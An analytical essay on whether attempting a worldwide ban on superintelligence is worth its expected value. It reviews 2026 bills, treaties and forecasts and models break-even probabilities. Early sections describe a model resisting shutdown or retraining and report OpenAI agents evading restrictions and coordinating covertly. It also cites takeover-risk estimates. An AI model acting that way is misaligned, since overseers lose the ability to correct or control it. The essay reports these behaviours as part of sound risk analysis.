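# The expected value of attempting a global ban on superhuman AI

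## The proposed ban and the choice it poses

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and software engineering to persuasion and military planning. It does not yet exist, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it. Since 2025 a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners have asked governments to outlaw its development worldwide. Some of their opponents think the danger is imaginary. Others would welcome a worldwide ban that worked but doubt that anyone should attempt one, because the campaign may fail, a secret project may evade the ban, or the ban may bind only the countries that were already the most careful.

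### Why some researchers want a ban

The case for a ban starts with how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a modern AI model rather than write it line by line. They feed enormous quantities of data through a network of adjustable numbers, while a program repeatedly changes the numbers until the outputs score well. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised AI chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Engineers can test the resulting system but cannot read how it works. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made this point in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026, and cited a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models.

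The argument then continues roughly as follows. Companies want models that act on their own for long stretches because such agents are more useful than chatbots. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainers, but this doesn't guarantee that a model has the goals they intended. A sufficiently capable model with somewhat different goals would have a reason to resist shutdown or retraining, since either would keep it from achieving them. Overseers can find and repair this fault in a model weaker than they are, but they may find it too late or never in one that outperforms them at hacking, planning and persuasion. Miotti thinks alignment, the research on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, is falling far behind the growth in what the systems can do.

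Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. Over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. So a leading developer can lose track of what its own agents are doing. But OpenAI did find the agents, which were nowhere near superintelligent, and the incident falls far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction. The case for that risk still depends on arguments about systems that nobody has built. Official bodies are more cautious than campaigners. The UK's AI Security Institute has described an irreversible loss of control as a worst case, not a forecast, as the Labour peer Lord Hunt noted in *Why we need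 a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

The ban must be worldwide because, if nobody can control a superintelligence, a country that declines to build one gains little safety as long as another country goes ahead. Developers also don't want to stop alone. Hunt points to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. A ban would give developers the assurance, missing from such offers, that others would stop too.

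Miotti also thinks that governments could enforce a ban, because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. Nvidia in the US designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. The largest data centres draw as much power as a small city and are visible in satellite images. Miotti expects a ban to become harder to enforce as better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips reduce the hardware a developer needs, which is the main reason the appeal is urgent.

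### The main proposals

The best known proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right. The AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The organisers' own polling, which the blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found 64% agreement, against 5% for the status quo. Because the campaign's organisers ran the poll, it is weak evidence of how voters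 would react to an actual ban and its drawbacks. The Statement does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or enforce the prohibition.

A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would begin with the US and China, and other countries could join later. The parties would agree not to develop superintelligence or allow it on their territory, limit the size of training runs, restrict some kinds of research, and put all but small clusters of AI chips under joint monitoring. They could respond to any attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military strikes. MIRI presents the treaty as a way to give researchers time to learn how to design superhuman AI safely.

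In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drawn up by ControlAI, in the UK. The text that the group circulated beforehand, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human minds. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. The draft would also ban AI research carried out largely by AI systems, and would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition. Its offences cover only activity in the UK.

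The American counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and halt the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The act would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements and export controls that prevent superintelligence anywhere.

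The sponsors have already changed the bill's threshold once. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Even this later threshold is lower than superintelligence as usually defined. A low threshold leaves more margin for error if capabilities jump, but it also forbids more AI that people would find useful.

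All four proposals call for a ban, meaning a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. They differ in whom they would bind. An effective ban covers every actor able to build superintelligence, and nobody evades it while it lasts. Evasion means secret development by an actor the ban covers. A partial ban covers only some of the actors able to build superintelligence. Either of the national bills, if passed on its own, would be a partial ban.

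### Where governments and laboratories stand

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The British government will not back Sobel's, though it is exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Without that backing, the bill is unlikely to pass, since private members' bills very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the Sanders–Casar bill when it was unveiled, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

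President Trump's position has shifted in tone more than in substance. In September, when asked whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month he told the UN General Assembly that the US would "only encourage superintelligence". In the same speech he announced that government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the promise concerned AI in general and was hardly a considered policy on systems that surpass all human ability. By early November he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

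On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he then opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* says he opposed any form of "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News's *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". A global ban would fall under either wording, since it would be both strong and international.

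China's public language is friendlier to cooperation. At the same talks, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, though this falls short of endorsing a prohibition (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two governments have reached narrow agreements. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that this would not affect the contest for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither agreement limits how capable an AI system may become.

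The laboratories have gone further than either government, but they are asking for a slower pace rather than a ban. On 12 September Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers showing that they have adequate safeguards before they build more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. But the limits would rise as safeguards improved, and the proposal would not make building superintelligence a crime. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti dismisses pacing on the grounds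 that a slower route to superintelligence ends in the same place. This overlooks the possibility that the extra time would let researchers solve the control problem, which is also what MIRI hopes to gain from its treaty.

### A good ban and a good attempt

Arguments about these proposals tend to run three questions together:

- Would an effective ban be good? This turns on how dangerous superintelligence is, what benefits the world would give up without it, and what enforcement would cost in money and liberty.
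- Can the world get one? This turns on whether the states that matter would agree, and whether they could catch one another cheating.
- Is attempting one better than the best alternative? This turns on everything above, and also on what happens when an attempt fails or only half succeeds.

The alternative to attempting a ban is the baseline, meaning whatever would happen if nobody attempted one. This includes the other safety measures that governments and companies would take instead, which might include pacing agreements among the laboratories.

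A person can want an effective ban and reasonably oppose attempting one. If a campaign would most likely produce a partial ban that stops the more careful developers and gives the lead to the rest, the attempt could leave us worse off than the baseline. Someone who thinks success is improbable may still favour an attempt if success would avert a catastrophe and failure would do little harm. The decision therefore depends on the likely results of an attempt, including a failed one, as well as on how good an effective ban would be.

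The exchange in Persuasion is a good example of the confusion, because Miotti moves straight from the danger to the remedy. Miotti argues that no technical method in sight would keep people in control, so an international prohibition is the only solution and governments should pursue it urgently. Miotti grants that Washington has little interest in cooperation, but replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and no country has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But that record concerns the use of nuclear weapons, not their spread. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. If one superintelligence anywhere is enough for disaster, as Miotti believes, a ban that let as many countries build one would have failed. For countries outside the agreement, Miotti suggests export controls,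 sanctions and intelligence cooperation, but doesn't estimate how often these would work or discuss the lasting effects of a failed attempt.

The reply, also in Persuasion, mostly disputes the danger. It denies that intelligence is a measurable quantity on which machines could overtake people, that self-improvement could accelerate without limit, and that AI systems will develop goals of their own. It argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity, for instance by designing a universal vaccine. The objection about measurement does little to weaken a definition like ControlAI's, because a system that could defeat the army and the police would be dangerous even if nobody could measure its intelligence. Every process of improvement levels off somewhere, but AI self-improvement might level off either below human ability or far above it. The point about benefits is stronger, because a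 lasting ban would forgo some of them.

If the reply is right about the danger, feasibility hardly matters, because even a ban that worked perfectly would be a mistake. The critic also complains that people like Miotti propose solutions that are "unrealistic and ineffectual", but a reader who is terrified of superintelligence might say the same. Proving a treaty impossible would not make superintelligence any safer, though Miotti would need to prove more than the danger to show that attempting a ban is wise.

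Sam Raus, a conservative commentator, doubts that China would abide by a ban, and argues that a domestic one would restrict the US while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept developing AI. This objection is stronger against the two national bills, which would bind their own countries first and leave the rest of the world to later diplomacy, than against MIRI's draft, which starts with the US and China together. Someone might agree with Miotti about the danger and with Raus about China. Whether that person should support an attempt depends on how likely each outcome is and how much better or worse it would be than the baseline.

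## The expected-value calculation

An attempt to ban superintelligence includes the campaign, the negotiations and any resulting law or treaty. It can end in four ways: an effective ban, a partial ban, an evaded ban (every capable actor joins, but at least one secretly continues development) or no ban.

If a country hasn't signed the treaty and a member also cheats, the treaty counts as partial, so the four outcomes don't overlap and their probabilities add up to 100%.

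The expected value of the attempt compares each of these outcomes with the baseline:

Value of attempting = sum over the four outcomes of [probability × (value of the outcome − value of the baseline)] − cost of the campaign

The calculation counts only the difference between attempting a ban and not attempting one. The world may be very dangerous under a partial ban, but if it would have been just as dangerous without the campaign, the attempt has done no harm.

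The simplest way to measure the value of attempting a ban is by how much it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The campaign's cost can be measured in the same unit, as the risk its money and staff could have removed through other safety work.

Risk is a crude measure because it treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that international restraint could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. A lasting ban would also give up the benefits of a safe superintelligence. Some studies therefore assign values to outcomes directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model in which winning the race safely is worth 1, and the loss from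 an uncontrolled superintelligence can be greater than 1. Readers can include liberty and lost benefits in the value of each outcome without changing the formula.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance of an effective ban, and let G be the number of percentage points by which an effective ban lowers the risk. Let L be the average number of points by which the other three outcomes raise it, and c the cost of the campaign in the same unit. The attempt then gains pG and loses (1 − p)L + c. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

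p* = (L + c) / (G + L)

If the chance of an effective ban is higher than p*, the attempt is worth making. L is an average weighted by how likely each kind of failure is, so the formula assumes the mix of failures stays the same as p changes.

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the calculation works and are not estimates. The baseline risk is 20%, and the campaign itself costs nothing.

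| Outcome | Probability | Catastrophe risk | Change from baseline (points) | Probability × change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective ban | 10% | 5% | −15 | −1.5 |
| Partial ban | 20% | 25% | +5 | +1.0 |
| Evaded ban | 5% | 30% | +10 | +0.5 |
| No ban | 65% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0 |

A partial ban is worse than the baseline here because development shifts to less careful actors, and an evaded ban is worse still because the development is secret. The expected value of the attempt is zero, which the break-even formula confirms. The 90% of cases that fail add 1.5 points in total, so the average failure adds 1.67 points. The break-even chance of an effective ban is therefore 1.67 / (15 + 1.67), or 10%, the same as the chance in the table.

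A small change to one entry breaks the tie. If a partial ban raises the risk by 2 points instead of 5, the attempt lowers the risk by 0.6 points, and the break-even probability drops to about 6%. If a partial ban lowers the risk by 5 points, the attempt lowers it by 2 points.

It is hard to say in advance whether that entry should be positive or negative. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled a leading country and a rival six months behind it. In the model, the risk of catastrophe was 80% when both raced. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cut this to 29%, but a domestic rule that capped the leader's monthly risk raised it to 97%. The model's inputs are assumptions, so these figures show only that the design of a partial measure can decide whether it helps.

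The entry for an effective ban is also less certain than it looks, because it has to include what happens after the ban ends. Gan found that a 24-month pause by both countries left a 7% risk if the danger ended as soon as one of them finished developing its most advanced system. If the second country then completed its programme too, and doing so carried its own risk, the same pause left a 79% risk, hardly better than a race.

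### Why the baseline matters most

Risk cannot exceed 100%, so the higher the baseline risk, the less a failed attempt can add to it. A failure could in principle add 80 percentage points to a baseline of 20%, but no more than 5 to a baseline of 95%.

Suppose the baseline risk is 95%, an effective ban would reduce it to 30%, and the four outcomes have the probabilities in the table. The 10% chance of an effective ban lowers the expected risk by 10% of 65 points, or 6.5 points. Partial and evaded bans have a combined probability of 25% and can each raise the risk by at most 5 points, so together they add at most 1.25 points to the expected risk. The attempt therefore lowers the expected risk by at least 5.25 points. Even if a failed campaign also made catastrophe certain, the attempt would still lower it by 2 points.

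The cap gives a general limit on the break-even probability. However badly the failures go, and leaving aside the campaign's own cost, p* cannot be higher than

(100% − baseline risk) / (100% − risk under an effective ban)

If a failed ban made catastrophe certain, a 95% baseline risk and a 30% risk under an effective ban would put the break-even chance of success at 5/70, or about 7%. With the original example's 20% and 5%, it would be 80/95, or about 84%. A pessimist about AI therefore doesn't need good odds to support an attempt, but an optimist might need very good ones, and could reasonably oppose a ban that was more likely than not to succeed if failure would be bad enough.

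This is why people who agree about feasibility can still disagree about attempting a ban. Suppose two people both give an effective ban a 5% chance, with the failures in the same proportions as before. The one with the 20% baseline and the risks in the table calculates that the attempt would raise the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. The one with the 95% baseline calculates that it would lower the risk by at least 1.9 points.

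A high baseline risk limits how much harm a failed attempt can do, but it doesn't guarantee that attempting a ban is beneficial. If superintelligence is so hard to control that a ban would only postpone disaster, an effective ban might lower the risk from 95% to 90%. A 10% chance of that lowers the expected risk by 0.5 percentage points, while the chance of failure could raise it by up to 1.25. To justify the attempt, someone who expects doom therefore also has to explain what would go better after the ban, or why it could last indefinitely.

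Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe cover almost the whole range. Gan's model takes its starting figure of 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan treats this as the upper end of a range and repeats the analysis at 25%. Both figures assume development at full speed, so they are too high as baselines for anyone who expects other safety policies to slow it down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard catastrophe as almost certain if anybody builds superintelligence. There are no past cases on which to base any of these estimates, and the disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon.

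### Two shortcuts

A ban can be worth attempting even if it probably won't work, though many people dismiss it for that reason. In the example, the ban fails 90% of the time, yet the chance of an effective one still takes 1.5 points off the risk. That would be an excellent result if failures did no harm and the campaign used no resources. Carlsmith makes the general point that efforts should be judged by their expected value at the margin, and that "X is unlikely to work" is a different claim from "here's why Y helps more". A low chance of success is a good reason to stay out only if failure does damage or the effort would achieve more elsewhere. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, since governments that expect a treaty to fail are less likely to negotiate one.

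Marginal effort needs its own calculation, because a donor or a minister can usually only shift the odds of each outcome slightly, not decide whether the attempt happens. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from "no ban" to "effective ban" lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points. If the same effort also moves three points from "no ban" to "partial ban", the gain disappears. Extra money for a campaign that is good at passing national laws but bad at securing treaties could therefore do harm, even when the attempt as a whole is worth making.

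The opposite shortcut is to justify an attempt solely because human survival is at stake, without counting the harm from a failed attempt that leaves behind a partial or evaded ban. If L and c are both zero, the break-even probability is also zero, and even a 1% chance of an effective ban is worth taking. But with the failures in the example, an attempt with a 1% chance of an effective ban would raise the risk by 1.5 percentage points.

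A failed attempt at a ban could do harm in several ways. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, warns that rules with enough loopholes could become an honour system, in which the people most concerned about the risks drop out of AI development. Carlsmith adds that a clumsy effort could produce a backlash without making anyone safer. Neither estimates the size of these effects. Even so, anyone who argues that a ban is worth attempting has to show either that failure would do little harm or that the outlook without a ban is so bad that the harm hardly matters.

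### The best alternative

Advocates of a ban sometimes overstate the value of attempting one by comparing it with a world in which nobody does anything about AI risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a world without superintelligence should not be treated as free of risk either. People would go on dying of disease and old age, and humanity would still face its other dangers, so the choice is between risky paths. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

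An attempt at a ban should be compared with the best policy that the same people could pursue instead. Suppose the 20% risk in the example assumes that governments do nothing more, but campaigning for a pacing agreement among the laboratories would lower the average risk to 18%. The baseline is then 18%, and attempting a ban is 2 points worse because it leaves the average risk at 20%.

But the alternative also has to be discounted for feasibility. A pacing agreement might cut the risk to 10% if it worked, but have only a 20% chance of being agreed. Its average risk is then 18%. A critic who compares the 10% with a ban's 20% is assuming that the pacing agreement succeeds while allowing for the ban to fail. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that sets out the conditions under which each of four strategies would succeed. The strategy they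 favour, building the ability to halt AI development and then halting it, depends on the fewest conditions. Other people might count the conditions differently, but every plan has some, including plans without a treaty.

Campaigning for a ban is often compatible with technical safety work. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but disagrees with advocates who think safety researchers should give up technical work to promote a ban. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts most weight on plans that need less political will, including one in which a small team inside an AI company uses a limited share of the company's compute. If a ban campaign draws on different people and money from technical safety work, it does that work little harm. If it takes the same researchers, or makes the companies less willing to cooperate with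 them, the expected-value calculation should include that loss.

### Why the probabilities move together

An effective ban requires governments to adopt it, rivals to join it and everyone to comply. Multiplying the overall chances of these conditions gives the chance of an effective ban only if the conditions are independent, and they probably aren't. If they were, and each had a 50% chance, the chance of an effective ban would be 12.5%.

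According to *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any country that seriously understood the danger would want to sign a treaty and help to enforce it, out of fear for its own people. If so, all three conditions depend on the same belief. Suppose there is an even chance that the belief takes hold among the major powers, and that each condition has an 80% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three hold rises from 12.5% to 26%, and the chance that none holds rises by the same amount. It becomes less likely that some conditions hold and others fail. Those mixed outcomes include the partial and evaded bans that do the damage.

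The argument that shared fear helps is weaker for governments that are only half convinced of the danger. They might be worried enough to sign a ban but still keep a secret programme as insurance.

The baseline varies with these probabilities too. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the scenario with the most political will and at 75% in the one with almost no dedicated effort. Governments alarmed enough to agree on a worldwide ban would probably have taken strong measures even without one. Suppose the baseline in the example is still 20% on average but only 12% in the cases where a ban would succeed. The effective ban then lowers the risk by 7 points instead of 15. Its contribution falls to 0.7 points, and the attempt raises the overall risk by 0.8 points.

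A ban might also be more likely to succeed when the baseline risk is higher, because a frightening accident could make a ban possible by showing AI to be more dangerous than people had thought. If the baseline in those cases were 35%, an effective ban would lower the risk by 30 percentage points, and the attempt would lower it by 1.5 points in expectation. Campaigners who expect to succeed only after a disaster should therefore use a different baseline from those who expect to succeed by persuasion.

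The risk of catastrophe also affects whether an agreement can hold. In Gan's model, countries will pay for monitoring only up to what they gain by cooperating. If development at full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, a pause is worth its monitoring cost for about three days. If the risk is 75%, both sides would keep to a pause for longer, from roughly the sixth month to the tenth. These dates depend on invented figures for what each country values, but it seems right that states will pay more to avoid a greater danger. If so, anyone who raises their estimate of the risk without a ban should probably also reconsider how feasible a ban is.

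### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Most of the numbers in the formula are unknown. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured even how much protection a month of safety research buys, and the chance that a rival government would cheat on a future treaty is harder still to measure. One response is to replace each number with a range and see whether the answer changes. If the attempt looks good across every plausible combination, or bad across every one, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the answer changes, the exercise at least shows which numbers deserve more research, such as the effect of a partial ban in the example.

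When the ranges don't settle the matter, the decision needs a rule. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the three main ones:

- Expected value gives each possible state of the world a probability, even a subjective one, and picks the action with the best average result.
- Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, looks only at the worst result of each action and picks the action whose worst result is least bad.
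- Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 because maximin seemed too pessimistic, looks at how far each action falls short of the best one available in each state. It picks the action whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that maximin and minimax regret, which are easy to mix up, give the same choice only in special cases. They give different choices in the running example. Suppose a partial ban might raise the risk by 10 points or lower it by 5, and nobody can say which is more likely. The other entries are unchanged.

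| Action | Risk if a partial ban harms | Risk if a partial ban helps | Worst risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt a ban | 21% | 18% | 21% | 1 point |
| Don't attempt | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2 points |

Under maximin, staying out is the better choice because its worst case is 20%, compared with 21% for the attempt. Minimax regret favours the attempt, because attempting could turn out at most 1 percentage point worse than staying out, while staying out could turn out 2 points worse than attempting. Expected value also favours the attempt as long as the harmful case is less than two-thirds likely.

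Minimax regret has been useful where analysts can list the possible states and calculate the results in each. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to choose a climate policy that performs tolerably across many model structures. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies it to rules for how an AI laboratory divides its compute. It defines a rule's regret as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best rule for each of 13 possible technologies, and the method doesn't require probabilities for those technologies.

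A ban is a harder case because people must choose the list of states by judgement, and their choice can determine the answer. With two actions and two states, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as treating the states as equally likely. If a partial ban might add 20 points rather than 10, the largest regret from attempting becomes 3 points and the choice reverses. Dominitz and Manski warn against listing too few states out of "incredible certitude", a firm belief without a credible basis, and against admitting every imaginable state, which ignores the available evidence. They don't think any of the three rules is uniquely rational.

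The high baseline is the biggest problem for minimax regret. If we add a state in which the baseline risk is 95% and an effective ban would reduce it to 30%, staying out could leave the risk at least 5.25 points higher. Minimax regret then favours the attempt again, even for someone who thinks this state has only a one in a thousand chance of being real. Under expected value, if the alternative is a state in which the attempt would add 1 point of risk, the attempt is worth making only if the 95% baseline is at least 16% likely. Expected value with openly stated ranges is therefore the better main method, and minimax regret is most useful for showing which possible mistake would be larger.

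## Estimating the chance that a ban is adopted

The 10% chance of an effective ban in the running example is invented, though it matches the lower figure in the most explicit public estimate. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, written for ControlAI by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour in April 2026, gives the group about a 10% chance of securing an international ban within a few years with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million.

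A ban can't work unless governments adopt it, so an effective ban can't be more likely than adoption. In the running example, every capable actor joins in 15% of cases, and somebody cheats in a third of those.

### ControlAI's estimate

Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is ignorance. Most of the lawmakers they met had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction, and half of those they briefed in the UK went on to support their campaign. By the end of 2025, a team of fewer than 15 people had signed up more than 110 British lawmakers. A budget of $50 million, which they say could be anything from $30 million to $80 million, would pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress and some $16 million of advertising. They expect weak opposition because almost nobody wants to die, so they expect to need far less than the roughly $400 million that abortion campaigns cost in 2024.

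The British results are weaker evidence than they look. The lawmakers signed a statement supporting binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not an international ban, and the government has since declined to back Sobel's bill. A shared wish to survive doesn't remove the opposition either, because many opponents of a ban doubt that superintelligence would kill anyone, or worry more about a rival getting it first.

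The authors had six barriers in mind when they chose their numbers:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
- Its most cautious assumptions hold, for example about how many people an advertising dollar reaches.
- The approach works at $50 million a year, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the US and in two or three other major countries.
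- The governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to act effectively.
- The US, China and other major powers decide that joining serves their interests and try to enforce the ban globally. Failing that, the countries behind it are strong enough to deter everyone else.

Half of this list concerns ControlAI's own growth. Most of the difficulty is in the last item, which combines getting two rival superpowers to agree and enforcing what they agree to. Even achieving that item would not guarantee an effective ban, since governments can try to enforce a rule and still miss a secret project.

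### The dispute over the number

The original title advertised a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year, but the authors say in a footnote that they produced the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling". One critic complained that nothing in the argument showed why the larger budget should give a 30% chance and not 3% or 0.3%. Another wanted evidence that the authors could forecast at all, such as old annual reports in which they had accurately predicted cost and success. Others defended the authors, arguing that rough numbers are a common way to express confidence, and that a good record in prediction markets may be weak evidence that someone can foresee what will happen to their own organisation.

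The authors changed the title but kept the estimate. They explained that two of them had guessed separately and had both arrived at figures near 10% and 30%. One had started by estimating the probability of passing each barrier, assuming the campaign had passed the earlier ones. This author stopped out of concern that a forecaster can make the overall probability as low as they like by adding more barriers. The author used a gut estimate instead, which was still slightly lower than the one the author would have given at the start.

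The agreement between the two guesses is weak evidence that they are accurate, because colleagues who run the same campaign share most of their information and hopes. The critics are right that a donor can learn hardly anything from the figures beyond how confident the authors feel. But the worry about adding barriers is legitimate.

### What multiplying does to an estimate

Suppose a ban has a 70% chance of passing each of six barriers, and passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the others. The chance of passing all six is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. This result is very sensitive to the chance assumed for each barrier. At 82% per barrier the total is 30%, and at 38% it is 0.3%, so the whole gap between ControlAI's estimate and its critic's can come from a disagreement about whether a typical barrier is fairly easy or rather hard to pass.

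The number of steps also affects the estimate. A forecaster could split the last barrier into three (the US joins, China joins, the coalition deters everyone else) and give each of them 70%. That makes eight steps and lowers the estimated chance of a ban to 6%, although nothing about the world has changed. If the chance of clearing the original barrier is 70%, the chances for its three parts should average about 89%. People rarely make that adjustment, which is why long lists tend to produce low estimates.

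Treating the steps as independent also usually makes the estimate too low, as it did with the three conditions for an effective ban. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be favourable, with a 95% chance of passing each barrier, or unfavourable, with a 45% chance. Each barrier still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of passing all six is 37%, about three times what it would be if the steps were independent. Early successes are evidence of a favourable climate, so the chance of passing the next barrier rises to 79% after one success and 94% after five. A forecaster who multiplies probabilities should therefore estimate each step's chance given that all the earlier ones succeeded.

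However closely the steps are linked, the chance of passing all of them cannot be higher than the chance of passing the hardest one. If the US and China have a 5% chance of agreeing to a ban, and there is a further 3% chance that a coalition without one of them deters the rest, the total is at most 8%, even if the campaign is certain to clear every other barrier. The disagreement over ControlAI's number is therefore mostly about what the great powers would do.

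### Forecasts of an agreement

Forecasting sites ask people with less at stake. Metaculus combines the predictions of volunteers, while users of Manifold bet with play money. Most of their questions concern a deal between the US and China. The exception, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, would also count a coalition led by the US that threatened outsiders with sanctions or force. (Frontier AI means the most capable systems, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most tasks.)

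| Site | Event | Forecast made | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research to reduce extinction risk, before 2027 | March 2026 | 6% |
| Metaculus | "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | June 2026 | 9% |
| Metaculus | "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?" | June 2026 | 5% |
| Metaculus | US and China sign any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, before 2030 | August 2025 | 26% |
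| Metaculus | US and China are party to such a treaty by 2030 | August 2025 | 16% |
| Manifold | Enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI, by the end of 2033 | March 2026 | 23% |

The two June forecasts, with 144 and 110 participants, are the best of these. Either event could happen without a ban on superintelligence, since an agreement could limit frontier AI and still leave a slower route open. The forecasts suggest that the chance of a ban that both countries join before 2030 is in the low single digits, well below ControlAI's 10%. They do not strictly contradict ControlAI's estimate, because the forecasters were not asked to assume that ControlAI would get its $50 million.

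The higher figures are easier to discount. A treaty that merely monitored AI development would satisfy the 2025 questions, which had fewer than 30 forecasters each. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), the forecast probability of this happening by 2030 was 20% in December 2024 and 19% the following July. Only about nine people had traded on the 2033 moratorium. All these forecasts also predate the autumn of 2026, when the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slower pace and Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen.

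Surveys of experts also suggest that international cooperation on AI will be limited, though they did not ask about a ban. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, collected 362 responses from foreign-policy specialists between April and June 2026. More than 80% gave the coherence of AI governance in 2035 a score below 50 out of 100, where 100 would mean that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. The median score was 29, which measures the expected extent of cooperation and not the probability of a treaty. Of the respondents who gave a location, 84% were in North America. Respondents most often named a US-China deal as the most likely trigger for a binding agreement among many countries.

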